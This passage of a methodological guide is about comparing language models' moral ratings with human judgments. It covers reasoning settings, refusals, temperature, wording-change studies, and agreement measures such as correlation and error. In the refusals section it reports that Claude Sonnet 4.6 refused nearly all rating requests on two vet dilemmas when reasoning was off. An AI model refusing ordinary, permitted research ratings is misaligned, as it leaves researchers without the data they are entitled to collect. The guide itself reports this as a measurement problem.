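Thinking step by step halved how often models answered no to both versions, but they also answered yes to both more often, which cancelled about half of the improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that when models answer first, they say no prematurely and then rationalise it. This fits the pattern, although the last two instructions are also longer and more confusing than the others.

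In newer models, reasoning is often a setting rather than an instruction. Reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes/no contrast 0.70 points closer to zero in Huang's tests, and at maximum reasoning all of Claude Opus 5's measured biases were small. But GPT-5.4-mini was less coherent with low reasoning than with none. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee it, since Claude Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1% of calls at its low setting. Researchers should run the same stories with and without reasoning and report how much reasoning the model did. Only comparison with the human answers can establish which version predicts them better, even if the study asks people for a quick verdict and the version without reasoning may seem the fairer match.

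### The model's own view and its prediction of people's

To study a model's advice, researchers should ask the model "Was it wrong?" To use the model as a stand-in for participants, they should ask "Would most people say it was wrong?" or tell it to answer as a participant would. Studies that ask for the model's own view do not test how well it predicts human opinion, so their results should not be described as failed predictions.

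In a preprint of the 2025 study *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, models were asked both to advise on a dilemma and to emulate a research participant. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, so telling a model to play a participant did not make its answers humanlike.

To check whether a model distinguishes the two tasks, researchers can ask both questions about the same stories in separate conversations. They should include stories where a chatbot's advice probably differs from what people do, such as the collective action problems. If the model advises generosity and predicts that people will be just as generous, it has probably given its own view in answer to both questions.

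### Refusals and invalid answers

When a model in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* replied that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This fills gaps in the data, but the answers come from a different prompt, so the procedure works best when researchers mark those answers and repeat the analysis without them.

Dropping invalid answers is riskier when there are many. In Oh and Demberg's replication, only 79.77% of 50,000 responses clearly chose a case, and the analysis excluded the rest. Suppose that 60% of the valid answers favoured the young. That share would fall to 48% of all responses if every excluded answer had favoured the old, and rise to 68% if every one had favoured the young. Calculating these limits is quick and shows whether the excluded answers could reverse the conclusion.

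Refusals also cluster on particular stories and can depend on seemingly unrelated settings. About 4% of responses in Huang's main data counted as refusals, most of them on two dilemmas about a vet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 rating requests for these dilemmas with reasoning off, and none when Huang gave it a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. In some of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's apparent refusals, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to give a numerical rating. Researchers should therefore count refusals for each story and setting, and separate refusals to discuss the story from objections to the format.

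### Temperature and repeated tests

Studies differ in the temperature they use. Oh and Demberg used 0.6 and Huang used 1, while *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* relied on the defaults of the companies' websites. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would raise a model's share of yes answers from 60% to about 66%. The majority verdict would stay the same, but the model would no longer match a human group that split 60 to 40. Researchers can rerun some of the stories at a second temperature, though some reasoning models accept only the default.

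Repeating a question in one form measures how much a model's answers vary by chance, but misses how much they depend on the form. At a temperature of 1, models in Huang's study gave the same rating every time in 40% of the repeated rating questions. For the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation across rating forms came from the form and only 10% from chance differences between repeats. With 100 calls per story, ten repeats of each of ten balanced forms are therefore usually more informative than 100 repeats of one.

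Models also change over time, sometimes under the same name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started refusing the vet dilemmas between two of Huang's rounds of data collection. Researchers should record the exact version and date, and rerun a fixed subset of stories some weeks later. They should compare both the ranking of the stories and the average answer, since a model's answers can become harsher on every story without changing the ranking.

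The program a researcher uses to access the model also matters, because it may add its own text to the prompt. Huang collected Gemini 3 Flash's ratings through such a program and then directly from Google's service. The two sets correlated at only about .70, and the model's position on a dilemma differed by an average of 0.34 on the scale from −1 to 1. A study that uses a chat website may therefore measure the effect of the website's hidden instructions along with the model's own judgments.

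### How much of the human procedure to copy

The model should receive everything that could affect a person's judgment, including the instructions, any definitions of terms, the story, the exact question, the options and the scale labels. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* did this by reusing the original wording, options and rating scale. Researchers can leave out consent forms and payment details, but they have to translate on-screen controls into words. For example, "Answer only yes or no" is a fair equivalent of two buttons, since a person who sees two buttons can't reply "it depends". Lee and colleagues also told their models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. That instruction would make a comparison with people unfair if the participants could skip a question or choose a midpoint.

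It is harder to decide whether the model should see one story or several in each conversation. Participants usually judge several and remember the earlier ones, so a theft may seem milder after a murder. A model that gets each story in a new conversation has no such memory, while in one long conversation it also sees its own earlier answers and may simply repeat them. If the researchers shuffled the stories for people, order effects partly cancel out in the human averages, and a new conversation for each story is a reasonable default. If everyone saw the same order, researchers should also give the model the stories in that order within one conversation, at least for a subset, to see whether it changes the answers.

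Each participant should see only one version of a reversed question, because someone who reads "Do you approve?" and a minute later "Do you oppose?" can notice the connection and make the answers agree. A model asked in separate conversations cannot do this. Reversal is as necessary for people as for models, since people tend to agree with whatever a survey asserts, an effect that Braun, citing Krosnick (1999), puts at around 10%. If researchers average both directions for the model but ask people in only one, they remove the format's effect from the model's answers but not from the participants'.

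## Testing the effect of scenario wording

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and reword the story. Whether a model's answer should change depends on whether the new wording changes what happened.

Suppose a customer tells a store owner that she gave him too much change. A paraphrase saying that he let the shopkeeper know she had handed him more than she owed keeps the meaning, so a model's rating should stay the same, apart from any small difference the paraphrase makes to people's ratings. If the owner instead gave him too little change, he is only asking for his own money and is no longer being honest at his own expense. In a study by Schröder and colleagues, people rated the original act 2.85 on average and the altered act 1.32, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). A model that judged as they did would lower its rating by about 1.5 points, but GPT-4o-mini's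 rating fell only from 3.85 to 3.78.

Models should be tested both with paraphrases and with rewordings that change a story's meaning. A model that gives every story the same rating will pass any test made of paraphrases, while one whose ratings change with every rewording may appear to respond to meaning. Researchers sometimes confuse these two failures. Dillion and colleagues cite Schröder's group as evidence that models are too sensitive to wording, but that group criticized models because their ratings hardly changed when the meaning did.

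### Changing the meaning but few of the words

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios Dillion's group used in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, keeping most of the words. Sometimes they changed only one letter, so that a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate original or reworded items.

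The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (which the paper's tables call GPT-4), Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on responses from psychology experiments. They gave the models the participants' instructions, which warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not errors. The prompt also included a few example scenarios with ratings. The researchers repeated each query ten times.

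| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

The last column does not show the direction of the change. The human average changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's average did not change sign on any.

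All the original acts were clearly good or clearly bad, with no human average between −1.96 and 2.40, so a program that could only label each act "good" or "bad" would have correlated with people's ratings at about .99. Most of the reworded acts fell near the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to achieve. Some of the drop in correlation would therefore probably have occurred even if the models had understood every change.

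A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by ignoring the new wording. The paper includes this baseline as the correlation between each model's ratings of the original items and people's ratings of the reworded items. For GPT-4o-mini it was .52, and the correlation using the model's ratings of the reworded items was only .01 higher. The gain was .09 for Llama and .05 for Centaur, while GPT-3.5 scored slightly below its baseline.

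The researchers then looked at how ratings of the original items related to ratings of the reworded ones within each group. The correlation was .54 for people, .89 for GPT-3.5, .99 for GPT-4o-mini, .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur. The first two models differed significantly from people, but Llama and Centaur did not after a correction for making several comparisons. For these two, the researchers used a regression test devised by Chow in 1960:

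1. Plot each scenario as a point, with its original rating on the horizontal axis and its reworded rating on the vertical axis. Thirty scenarios give 30 points for people and 30 for the model.
2. Fit one straight line through all 60 points, and add up the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Call the total *S*.
3. Fit separate lines for people and for the model, and calculate their totals, *S*₁ and *S*₂.
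4. Calculate *F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/2] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/56]. The 2 is the number of extra quantities that a second line requires (a slope and an intercept), and the 56 is the number of points minus the four quantities in the two lines.

If rewording affects people and the model in the same way, separate lines will fit only slightly better than a shared one, and *F* will usually be close to 1. *F* was 5.47 for Llama (p = .007) and 6.36 for Centaur (p = .003), so in each case one line does not describe both people and the model.

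This is evidence of a difference, but the test doesn't show what kind. It doesn't compare people and the model on the same scenario, so a model could pass if its ratings shifted by the same amounts as people's but on different scenarios. It could also fail despite responding to every wording change as people do, if its ratings were a point harsher throughout.

### Why a model might miss the change

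Schröder and colleagues predicted the result from an argument about generalisation, which in machine learning means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. There is good reason to expect models to generalise when new inputs resemble the old ones. Because a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, they argue that the inputs must resemble each other in their tokens rather than their meanings. A model that has learned how people respond to one sentence should respond similarly to another that shares most of its tokens, even if the second means something quite different. They acknowledge that developers also train models on instructions and human feedback, but say their argument still applies because this training uses text too.

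If this is right, a good match on old scenarios is no assurance of a good match on new ones. The paper cites a precedent from tests of whether models can work out what someone else believes. Kosinski (2024) reported that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children on such tests. Hu and colleagues (2025) then showed that language models overlooked small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent so that anyone could see what was inside.

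The argument fits GPT-4o-mini well, but the study's other results suggest that it is too simple. Llama and Centaur received the same nearly identical sentences, and their ratings shifted a little over half as much as people's. Even GPT-4o-mini rated setting traps much less harshly when the targets were rats instead of stray cats. Token overlap therefore can't be the only thing that determines these ratings, and how much other factors affect a particular model has to be tested.

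### Whether the new sentences made sense

Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that several of the new sentences were incoherent. In one, a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closed an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. If readers cannot tell what a sentence describes, their average rating is a poor measure of their moral judgment, and it is unclear why a model should match it.

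To test this, they paired 72 of the 2023 scenarios with 72 coherent revisions. The revisions changed features known to affect moral judgment: how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, and whether the agent meant to do it. The sample of 727 people supplied the human ratings. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, correlations with these ratings were .97 to .98 on the original scenarios and .89 to .95 on the new ones. The average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.20.

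People also rated how confusing they found the scenarios, including the 60 from the earlier study.

| Scenarios | Average confusion | Average standard deviation of moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues, original | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| Dillion and colleagues, new | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Schröder and colleagues, original | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Schröder and colleagues, reworded | 2.70 | 1.66 |

The reworded items from the earlier study were the most confusing, and people disagreed most about them. Models also made larger errors on more confusing items, with error increasing by about 0.55 points for each additional point of confusion.

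Dillion and colleagues then asked whether this could explain the earlier result. On Schröder's items, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded version than for the original. When they adjusted for confusion, the gap fell to 0.63 points but was still significant. When they also adjusted for how much people's ratings varied, it fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. They concluded that confusing sentences probably caused much of the models' poor performance.

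### What the reply answers

The reply refutes the broad claim that models match people only on familiar sentences, since all four models rated 72 new, coherent scenarios nearly as well as the old ones. It also shows that the size of the drop in the earlier study is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary stories.

The statistical adjustment is less convincing. The 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the full original gap. Adjusting for variability may also remove part of the failure that the researchers want to measure. Nearly everyone agrees about plainly good or bad acts, so their ratings cluster near the end of the scale. When rewording moves the average towards the middle, the ratings usually spread out. The items with high variability therefore tend to be those whose meaning changed most, and a model that missed the change would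 make its largest errors on them. Dillion and colleagues partly concede this, noting that variability can reflect real disagreement as well as noise.

Random error in the human averages explains very little of the earlier result, because although participants may have been confused, there were enough of them to measure their average answers precisely. If Schröder's 374 participants were divided about evenly, around 187 people rated each version, which gives a typical standard error of 0.16 points. A perfect model's expected correlation on the reworded items would then be about .99, compared with GPT-4o-mini's .53.

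Some of the changes were also clear. Each arrow below points from the original act's average rating to the altered act's.

| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | Trying to locate its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
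| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Confusing wording does not explain the first three results well. An ordinary reader understands what it means to look for the key to someone else's briefcase, and GPT-4o-mini rated this slightly higher than looking for the owner. The result for the rats is more mixed. Schröder and colleagues present it as a failure because the model still rated the act as unethical, but its rating moved 2.37 points in the right direction, compared with 4.02 for people.

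Participants disagreed more about the prisoners item than about any other reworded item (standard deviation 2.93). Some may have misread "rightfully", and others may object to imprisonment in general. But their average rating was still well below zero, while the model's ten ratings were all close to 3.81.

Participants probably misread other items too. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76 on average, which seems far too generous unless many of them read *into* as *across*. People can evidently also respond to the sentence they expected, and without a comprehension check, researchers will count the misreading as a moral judgment.

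The new scenarios in the reply do not establish how models respond to small wording changes that clearly alter meaning. Dillion and colleagues describe their revisions as altering both wording and meaning, whereas Schröder's group kept nearly all the words so that the meaning changed while the tokens stayed similar. A model could also miss the changes and still correlate highly with people across the new scenarios if most of the changes were modest. For example, if people's ratings of the new versions correlated at .95 with their ratings of the originals, a model that ignored every revision could still correlate with people at around .92. Comparing how far the model's and people's ratings moved within each pair would better show whether the model missed the changes.

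The reply's analysis of Schröder's items pools results from four models, two of which were in the original study, so it can't show whether the word "rightfully" would affect GPT-5's judgments. The evidence supports only the conclusion that GPT-4o-mini's judgments did not reflect some wording changes that were obvious to readers. It is worth testing a current model on the four pairs in the table, which would take a few minutes, before applying this conclusion to it.

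### Adding consequences, emotion or a family tie

Sauter and Schirmer used a gentler kind of change. They kept the two available actions the same and added or replaced a detail that might make breaking a moral rule more acceptable. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The study has three variations:

- **Consequences.** The story adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
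- **Emotion.** It adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help on a recording.
- **Relationship.** The hostages are now "your family".

GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers removed those that were unnatural or impossible. This left 302 base dilemmas, with 269 variations about consequences, 138 about emotion and 178 about relationships. Of the 302 dilemmas, 108 had all three variations.

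The researchers gave the dilemmas to 22 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, with ten repeats for each combination of three question forms and two orders of the options. They measured the shift, the share of rule-breaking answers in the variation minus the share in the base version. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

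For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of any dilemma. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The models' figures come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| OpenAI models | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic models | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
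| DeepSeek models | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Meta models | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen models | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral models | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

The models' shifts are therefore similar in size to people's, a much closer match than in Schröder's study. However, most models responded most strongly to stated consequences, while people seemed to respond most strongly when the act would save someone close to them. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models give more weight to explicit arguments and people to intuition. They had told participants to follow their gut feeling, which may have contributed to the difference.

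All three changes clearly affected people, but it is much less clear which affected them most. The 95% intervals are 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for relationships, so the three effects may well be equal. The participants were also mostly young Europeans, and their 20 dilemmas came from only four moral rules.

Sauter and Schirmer also examined whether the dilemmas in which wording changed people's judgments most were the ones in which it changed each model's judgments most. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

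| Model | Same category as people on base dilemmas | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | .40 | .50 | .28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | .40 | .20 | .09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | .06 | .11 | .03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | .52 | .61 | .18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people least often on the base dilemmas in this table but followed two of the three human shifts best. The researchers conclude from cases like this that agreement on a story does not imply agreement on how changing the story should affect the judgment. The general point is sound, but these correlations are too noisy to rank models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must exceed about .45 to be unlikely to be due to chance.

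The human shifts for single dilemmas are also noisy. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people judged each one, so the shift for one dilemma has a standard error of 11 or 12 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer's reported effect sizes imply that people's shifts after added consequences had a standard deviation of about 11 points across dilemmas. Sampling error alone could produce nearly all of that variation, in which case even a perfect model could not reproduce the order of the dilemmas by size of shift.

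Individual dilemmas suggest where models and people differ, though the researchers chose them after seeing the results. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, stating a benefit shifted people's judgments moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations shifted people's judgments considerably but barely changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to training that rewards models for following instructions. Emphasising a dying patient's agony shifted people towards assisting the death but had no effect on most models, which may reflect safety training.

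Letting the models reason first made little difference in the two cases tested. GPT-5.1's shifts changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's response to consequences fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points, but its other shifts were nearly the same.

The study also lacks a control in which the new wording is morally irrelevant, as its authors acknowledge. The variations about consequences and emotion added roughly 10 to 12 words to a story of about 36. Some of the models' shift may be a reaction to any added text, which the design cannot distinguish from a response to the content. Every variation also favoured breaking the rule, so a model that tends to go along with the latest consideration in its prompt would look sensitive to context. Variations that favoured keeping the rule would help to detect this.

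The developer of a legal assistant may not want its answers to change when the client is a relative. Sauter and Schirmer showed that developers can adjust this sensitivity in at least one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the model's internal activity on each base dilemma and its variation, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activity on new dilemmas increased the shifts in its answers, and subtracting it reduced them. The intervention lowered scores on general ability tests by one to three percentage points.

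### A paired wording test

None of these three studies put paraphrases and changes of meaning side by side on the same stories. A test that does so could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose varied originals.** Include acts that people rate near the middle of the scale as well as very good and very bad ones. New stories are preferable, since a model may have seen published ones in training.

2. **Write four versions of each story.** These are the original, a paraphrase, a version that changes one morally relevant fact in as few words as possible, and a version that changes about as many words without moral relevance (the customer's coat is green instead of blue). Across the set, about half of the relevant changes should make the act better and half worse.

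3. **Check that readers understand them.** Ask a pilot group what happened in each version and how confusing it was. To check the paraphrases, ask whether one version could be true while the other is false. A model can help to find unclear sentences beforehand: in Dillion and colleagues' data, GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at .81 with people's own ratings. Drop or rewrite unclear items before testing any model's moral judgments.

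4. **Collect new human ratings.** Give each participant one randomly chosen version of each story. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and 100 people rate each version, the standard error of a shift is √(4/100 + 4/100), or 0.28 points. This is enough to detect a shift like the one for the prisoners, but not one of a quarter of a point.

5. **Ask the model under the same conditions.** Put each version in a separate conversation and keep the question, scale and settings the same. Apply any reversal of the question or scale to every version.

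6. **Compare the shifts pair by pair.** For each pair, subtract the original's average rating from the new version's, once for people and once for the model. For paraphrases and irrelevant changes, both results should be near zero. For relevant changes, take the distance between the two results and average it over all pairs. Compare this with the score of a model that never moves, which is simply the average size of the human shift. On Schröder's 30 pairs, GPT-4o-mini's average distance was about 1.9 points and a model that never moved would have scored 2.2.

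7. **Report the reversals.** Count the pairs on which people's average crosses the middle of the scale, and how often the model's does too. An average distance can hide a model that handles small changes well and misses the few that turn a good act into a bad one.

Researchers who keep strange sentences, for instance to test whether a model reads closely, should analyse them separately. They should also tell both people and models that the wording is intentional, as Schröder and colleagues did, because a reader who thinks "mosquito" is a mistake will judge a different story from the one written.

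## Measuring agreement on average judgments

Researchers can use several measures to compare a model's ratings with people's average ratings of the same stories, and these measures often give conflicting results. In this invented example, people and a model rate six acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Act | Human average | Model's rating | Error (model minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
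| Stealing from a colleague's wallet | −3 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| Reading a partner's messages | −2 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Skipping a promised lunch | −1 | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Holding a door for a stranger | 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Helping a neighbour move house | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Giving a kidney to a friend | 3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation is about .93, but the model's ratings differ from the human averages by a mean of 1.8 points, nearly a quarter of the width of the scale.

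### What each measure captures

In the formulas below, *h* is the human average for a story and *m* is the model's rating.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson's *r*) | Σ(*h* − mean *h*)(*m* − mean *m*) / √[Σ(*h* − mean *h*)² × Σ(*m* − mean *m*)²] | .93 | Same ranking, approximately |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | The same formula, with each rating replaced by its rank | .89 | Same ranking |
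| Mean absolute error | Average of \|*m* − *h*\| | 1.8 | Same level |
| Mean squared error | Average of (*m* − *h*)² | 3.8 | Same level, with large misses counting for more |
| Signed bias | Average of *m* − *h* | 0 | Whether the model is harsher or more lenient overall |

None of these measures shows whether the model responds to each feature of a story as people do, or whether its answers vary as much as theirs.

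Correlation is unaffected by differences in level or spread because the formula subtracts each group's average and divides by its spread. Signed bias doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model is 1.8 points too harsh on the wrong acts and 1.8 points too generous on the good ones, and these errors cancel out.

Mean squared error is the sum of three parts, *b*², (*s*ₘ − *s*ₕ)² and 2*s*ₘ*s*ₕ(1 − *r*), where *b* is the signed bias and *s*ₘ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations of the model's ratings and the human averages. In the example, the parts are 0, 2.7 and 1.1. Most of the error comes from the model's ratings being too spread out, which a researcher can correct. Multiplying every model rating by 0.53 would reduce the mean squared error from 3.8 to 0.6 and leave the correlation unchanged. Choosing the multiplier requires human ratings, and the researcher should test it on stories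 that were not used to choose it.

Some graphs also hide differences in level. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compares models' praise and criticism of various actions with earlier human evaluations, and reports rank correlations from .65 for Llama 3 to .81 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its graphs rescale both sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then mark the diagonal as perfect alignment. With the same rescaling, the theft in the example would score −1.39 for people and −1.00 for the model, so the model would seem more lenient than people, although its actual rating was harsher.

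### How the range of stories affects the correlation

Among the three wrong acts, the correlation is .5, because the model rates reading the messages as worse than the theft. It is also .5 among the three good acts. The overall correlation is much higher because the model rates every good act above every wrong one. A program that answered −3.8 for every wrong act and 3.8 for every good one would also score about .93, so the model's finer distinctions add almost nothing to the correlation.

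The range of the stories affects the correlation even when a model's errors are equally large across that range. Suppose the model's ratings equal the human averages plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected correlation is about *s*ₕ/√(*s*ₕ² + 1), where *s*ₕ is the standard deviation of the human averages. This gives .93 if the stories run from cruelty to heroism and *s*ₕ is 2.5, but .45 if they are all petty wrongs and *s*ₕ is 0.5. The mean absolute error would be about 0.8 points in both cases.

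A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how much the stories vary. Researchers can report it separately for good and bad acts, or for bands of severity, alongside the error in scale points. A lower correlation within a band does not necessarily mean the model is worse there, because the noise ceiling is also lower when the stories are more alike.

### Measures for yes-or-no judgments

When people answer yes or no, researchers can compare the share who said yes for each story with the model's probability of saying yes. Mean absolute error is calculated as before, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues used three other measures for the MoCa stories.

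Three-way verdict agreement is the number of stories on which the model and the participants give the same verdict (yes, no or ambiguous). A story is ambiguous if 40% to 60% of participants answer yes, and the same limits apply to the model's probability of yes. This tests whether the model reaches the majority verdict, but it ignores the size of the difference, so 59% and 61% count as a mismatch, while 61% and 99% count as a match.

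The area under the curve (AUC), which leaves out the ambiguous stories, is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of yes to a randomly chosen yes story than to a randomly chosen no story, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. AUC measures only how the model ranks the stories, not how high its probabilities are or which verdicts it gives. A model that gave every yes story a probability of 0.30 and every no story 0.20 would score 1, even though it gave no the higher probability on all of them.

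Cross-entropy penalises confident errors. For a story to which a share *p* of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability *q*, it is usually −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]. If 80% of people say yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.8 scores 0.50, the lowest possible score for that story. A probability of 0.6 scores 0.59 and one of 0.99 scores 0.93, although both are about 0.2 from the human share. Like absolute error on shares, cross-entropy reflects both the level of the answers and their spread, because the share saying yes determines the spread when there are only two possible answers.

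The 2023 MoCa results show how much the choice of measure matters. The models are obsolete, but measures can conflict in the same way for any model. The table includes only models whose probabilities Nie and colleagues could read, because they advise against comparing these models with chat models.

| Stories | Model | Agreement | AUC | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
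| Causal | GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) | 41.3% | .67 | .41 | 1.39 |
| Causal | Alpaca-7B | 32.3% | .51 | .28 | 0.65 |
| Moral | GPT-3.5 (davinci-v2), ordinary prompt | 32.3% | .67 | .30 | 0.74 |
| Moral | GPT-3.5 (davinci-v2), optimised prompt | 40.4% | .46 | .28 | 0.63 |

On the causal stories, Alpaca, a small open model, had much lower errors than GPT-3.5 but barely distinguished the yes stories from the no stories. This is likely because its probabilities stayed near 0.5. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, close to Alpaca's 0.65, while GPT-3.5's confident mistakes greatly increased its cross-entropy.

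On the moral stories, an automatic search for a better prompt improved three of the four measures. But the AUC fell from .67 to .46, so the model no longer separated yes stories from no stories better than chance. The new prompt may have moved the model's answers towards the middle, which helps when nearly half the stories are ambiguous.

### The dispute over a correlation of .95

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgments had a correlation of .95 with average human judgments across 464 scenarios. According to Schröder and colleagues, the correlation held across ages and genders. The scenarios included moral acts as well as immoral ones, which ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. Such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely, so the result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could tell good acts from bad ones but weaker evidence that it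 could rank similar wrongs.

Readers can easily mistake a high correlation for nearly identical ratings. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* said a correlation of over .93 across hundreds of scenarios showed that human and AI evaluations were "almost identical", and suggested that ChatGPT could aid moral reasoning about public policy. The invented model above has the same correlation, but it rates skipping lunch with a friend as worse than people rate stealing from a wallet.

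Matthew Grizzard and colleagues then tested whether a high correlation concealed errors of this kind. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed meaningfully from the human averages on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

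One model gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This gap is partly expected, because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value, even if each person chooses from a few whole numbers, whereas a model's single answer is more likely to be a round number. Still, when a model gives several situations the same score, it cannot reproduce the differences people see between them.

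Schröder and colleagues' data show the same exaggeration in GPT-4o-mini. Despite the correlation of .99 on the original items, its ratings were usually closer to the ends of the scale than people's:

| Act | Human average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
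| Declining a high-paying job with a weapons maker on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 |

In 2026, Dillion and colleagues reported squared errors as well as correlations for four models on their 72 original and 72 new scenarios.

| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | Squared error, original | Squared error, new | Squared error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 | 1.92 |
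| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, at .97, but Qwen, a much smaller open model, had a squared error only slightly more than half of GPT-5's. Which of the two is closer to people therefore depends on the measure. The same was true in the survey on family values, where GPT-4.1 had the higher correlation and Llama 3.3 had the smaller error.

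The three-part formula may explain why GPT-5 and Qwen changed places. On the original scenarios, GPT-5's signed bias was almost exactly zero, so nearly all its error must come from the spread of its ratings or the imperfect correlation. If the human averages had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a correlation of .98 and a squared error of 0.90 would mean that GPT-5's ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.3 or 1.6. The higher figure is more plausible, given the exaggeration in other OpenAI models.

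With the best linear rescaling, GPT-5's squared error would fall to roughly 0.25 and Qwen's to roughly 0.37. These estimates are rough because they depend on the assumed spread and on rounded correlations. If they are about right, Qwen is the better choice for someone using the raw ratings, and GPT-5 may be better for someone with enough human ratings to correct its scale.

Dillion and colleagues also tested for signed bias and found no significant bias in GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. They suggest that newer models, especially GPT-5 and Qwen, may overestimate or underestimate human judgments less systematically. That may be true of the overall average, but the test cannot detect a model that rates bad acts too harshly and good acts too generously, the pattern Grizzard's group found. Testing bad and good acts separately would detect it.

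### Comparing the model with simple alternatives

An agreement score means little without a baseline, such as the score from giving the same answer to every story. On MoCa's 62 stories about moral permissibility, GPT-4 reached 41.9% three-way agreement, the highest of the models tested. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have reached 46.8%, because 29 of the stories were ambiguous. GPT-4's score looks less poor given that a model that always answers yes or no could match at most 33 of the 62 stories, or 53%. On the 144 causal stories, GPT-4 did beat the best constant answer, scoring 43.1% against 34.7% for always answering "no".

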